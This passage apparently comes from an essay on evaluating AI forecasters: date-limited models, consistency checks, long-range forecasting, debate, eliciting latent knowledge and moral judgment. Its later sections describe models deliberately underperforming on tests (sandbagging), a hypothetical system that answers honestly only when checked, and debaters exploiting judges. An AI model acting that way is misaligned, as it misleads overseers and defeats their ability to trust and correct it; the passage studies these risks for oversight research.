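Models with recent cut-offs have more text to learn from. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series with a cut-off in each month from 2013 to 2024. Share portfolios based on these models did nearly as well as those based on models that had seen later text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) also found that leakage of later text had only a modest effect on predicting share returns from news. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a date-limited model extracted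 slightly less from headlines than one ordinary model and slightly more than another. The date-limited models are small, so He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, treat their accuracy as a lower bound on how much anyone could have predicted without seeing later text.

These results are reassuring about one use of backtests. But judging whether a headline is good news for tomorrow's share price takes very little foresight, and leakage could matter much more for a question about the next ten years.

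### Credences that contradict each other

An early user of FiveThirtyNine asked it how likely Iran was to have a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050. The bot gave 35%, 30% and 30%. We can tell that at least one of these is wrong without waiting for the outcome, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

Other contradictions take a little arithmetic. Suppose that a forecaster gives A a probability of 60%, B 30%, and "A or B" 95%. By the rules of probability,

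P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

so "A or B" can't be more likely than 90%. If she were willing to bet at her own probabilities, you could take money from her without knowing anything about A or B. You would buy two tickets from her, one paying £1 if A happens (for 60p) and one paying £1 if B happens (for 30p), and sell her a ticket on "A or B" for 95p. You would start 5p ahead, and whenever you owed her £1 she would owe you at least as much.

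We can't tell from the contradiction which of her three numbers is wrong, or by how much. If she changed them to 61.7%, 31.7% and 93.3%, the sum of her three squared errors would be lower whatever happened, but perhaps by less than 0.001. Removing a contradiction can therefore leave almost all of the error.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests for systems whose answers people can no longer check. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than half a point on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. They also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions.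 In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

For forecasting, they counted how often a model's answers strongly violated a rule. They also tried telling the model to come up with the opposite question and answer it together with the original.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, also answering the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
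| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% | 69% |

The instruction helped with the rule it targeted but not with the others. The last rule was tested only 51 times, so the apparent worsening from 59% to 69% may be chance. Either way, when a developer has trained a system to pass certain checks, passing them is weak evidence that the system is consistent in general.

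Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They scored several models on ten consistency rules and compared the results with the models' Brier scores, where lower is better, on questions that had resolved. Violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) predicted the Brier score best, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that P(A) and P(not A) must sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke it more tended to forecast slightly better.

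Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models do better at both. Paleka and colleagues built a program that corrected a model's contradictions, which made the model more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over a few years.

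Newer models do better, though not on everything. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks that compare possible outcomes of the same event. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the rule that an event's probability should equal the average of its probabilities with and without some condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. Two models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models update their beliefs on new evidence much more accurately when they can reason before answering. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems still give contradictory forecasts when they answer related questions separately, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. Its method gives a model all the related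 forecasts, with the reasoning behind each, and has the model reconcile them.

A system could pass every possible consistency check and still be wrong about nearly everything. For example, someone who is wrongly certain that a hidden planet will hit the Earth in 2031 can have perfectly consistent credences about house prices in 2032.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A doctor who is good at diagnosing living patients would probably also be good at working out what killed Napoleon from reports of his illness, even though nobody could confirm her answer. The diseases and the reasoning are the same. Her record would be much weaker evidence that she could predict what medicine will look like in 2100. Similarly, whether an AI's record on questions we can check is good evidence about its answers to questions we can't check depends on what made it accurate.

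If a system does well because it reads more news than people can, its advantage should shrink as the forecast gets longer, because today's news contains little information about events fifty years away. An advantage in judgment is more likely to last. But developers can train judgment only on questions that resolve soon enough to score, so training would not correct a habit that improves three-month forecasts but worsens thirty-year ones. The range of questions also matters. Paleka and colleagues, in their paper on pitfalls, note that about half the ForecastBench questions they examined came from a single database of armed conflicts, and they see little evidence that skill on current benchmarks generalises.

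Researchers can check whether the systems that are best at one-month forecasts are also best at one-year and five-year forecasts. If they are, it is reasonable to expect the pattern to continue somewhat further. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) warns against assuming the pattern. It compared 28 models on FBSim, a benchmark in which they forecast the same quantities over seven lengths of time. More capable models did better over the shortest (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and performance) but worse over the longest (−0.42). They had followed trends upwards and raised the top of their predicted ranges, which hurt their scores badly when a trend broke.

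The reversal comes from one benchmark, and its true size may be small, since the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02. But anyone who had chosen a model by its short-range record would probably have chosen badly for long-range questions. That mistake is easy to correct once the long-range results are in, but for real forecasts of 2076 we won't have those results until 2076.

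Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is very limited. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the one bright spot, but that study tested people rather than AI systems. For the effects of policies, the best intermediate test is probably to predict the results of randomised trials that have finished but not yet reported. AI systems already predict some of these results usefully. Predicting the results of a trial of cash payments in forty villages is more like predicting the effects of a national welfare reform than forecasting an election is, but the trial can't show how the reform would affect prices, taxes or the next election.

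### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A debater who misquotes a document from an archive can expect the other to quote the correct passage, and the judge only has to read that passage, not the whole archive.

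*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions whose answers they were unlikely to know. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, an improvement that luck is unlikely to explain (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but that comparison has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a carry-over. When weaker AI models were the judges, the results ranged from significant improvements to declines.

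*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges. In its experiments, a critic's arguments help a weak model decide whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four contests between an overseer and a stronger system. The overseer did best in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the other system became stronger. If the trend continues, debate will help less as systems become stronger and people need it more.

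Even after the debates, human judges were wrong on more than 40% of the questions. All these experiments needed an answer key to show that debate had helped. Debate should work best when a dispute comes down to something small the judge can verify. Two systems arguing about whether a carbon tax reduced emissions may end up disagreeing about one figure in a table. If they argue about whether people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, they may end up disagreeing about a premise the judge finds plausible or not, and a persuasive debater could exploit that.

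### What a system believes and what it says

So far we have mostly assumed that a system reports what it believes. In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center called the problem of getting it to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and a person who watches the vault through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model of the vault may include the theft, although the person's screen looks normal.

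Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers that people judge correct. The AI could learn to report what it knows, or to report what a person looking at the screen would believe. Both earn the same reward as long as the person is right. The answers differ only when the person is mistaken, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer to train on.

In 2019, Christiano had described what a solution would have to achieve. Roughly, a questioner "epistemically dominates" a computation if we would always adopt the questioner's beliefs over any we could reasonably attribute to the computation, once we had learned both. In the diamond case, the questioner would know about the theft if anything in the AI's workings amounted to knowing about it. A human couldn't manage this alone, but Christiano hoped one could with access to the computation's internal workings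 and help from other AI systems.

Christiano's aim is almost the reverse of Bostrom's principle. He wants to give a machine's overseers a vantage point at least as good as the machine's, so that they don't have to take its word for anything. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a large AI system.

A system may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, some models did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. The same behaviour could hide a superior vantage point. If a system gives 70% to events that it believes are 90% likely, and 90% of them happen, its Brier score will be 0.13 instead of 0.09, where lower is better. A person who scored 0.11 would then seem the better forecaster.

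When questions can be checked, people could use the system's record to correct these forecasts. A worse case is a system that answers honestly whenever someone will check and misleads only when nobody can. Its record would be identical to an honest system's, so people couldn't tell the two apart however many resolved questions they examined.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help here, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Investigators rely on this when they question suspects separately. The checks should work on a system that improvises its lies, but less well on one that could work out everything its false story implies before answering the first question.

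### Moral questions

Bostrom devised his principle for choosing an AI's values, and what would count as a good record on moral questions depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. A realist might want to use history to check a model's moral judgments. If a model trained only on text from before 1750, when most people accepted slavery, argued that slavery was wrong, that would seem to show moral insight.

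This test scores the model against today's opinions, so it would penalise a system for being ahead of us, even though that would be the reason for deferring to it. Suppose most people today are right about eight out of ten moral questions. A system that was right about all ten would score 80%, while one that copied us would score 100%. Also, some people had condemned slavery before 1750, so the model might only have repeated them. Modern values could also leak into old text, which Luo and colleagues say is harder to detect than a leaked fact.

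For a realist, a better record would be one of errors that a system found and people then admitted. Moral arguments contain factual claims and logical steps, and philosophers sometimes accept that their own arguments fail. If a system often found such mistakes, and its own arguments survived the same scrutiny, we would have some reason to trust its moral reasoning. But many moral theories may be free of factual and logical mistakes, and no such record would settle, for example, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one.

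Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but they disagree about whether moral judgments can still be correct. Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to describe such facts and that all of them fail, so no system could have more true beliefs than we do about what is right. It could only be better informed about everything else. Other anti-realists think that a moral judgment is correct, for a person or a society, if it would survive informed reflection. On that view, a system could try to predict which judgments would survive. Bostrom's main example, coherent extrapolated volition, depends on a similar prediction about what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

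Researchers could test, over a short period, whether an AI system predicts how people's views will change on reflection better than they do themselves. They might ask the system to predict what each of 200 people will think about assisted dying after a week of hearing evidence and arguments, and ask the people to predict this about themselves. If the system's predictions were more accurate, it would have a superior vantage point on where those people's reflection leads, at least over a week. This would still leave doubt about whether it could predict what humanity would want after centuries of thought, just as success in forecasting next month's election would leave doubt about a forecast for 2076.

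People's conclusions may also depend on which arguments they hear first, in which case there is no single answer to predict. A system that supplied the arguments could make its own prediction come true. Fluri and colleagues raise this problem for any prediction that affects its outcome, and point out that each of several different predictions could turn out correct if people heard it. In an experiment, researchers could keep the prediction secret and have someone other than the system choose the arguments. That would be much harder in a society where most people discussed moral questions with the same system.
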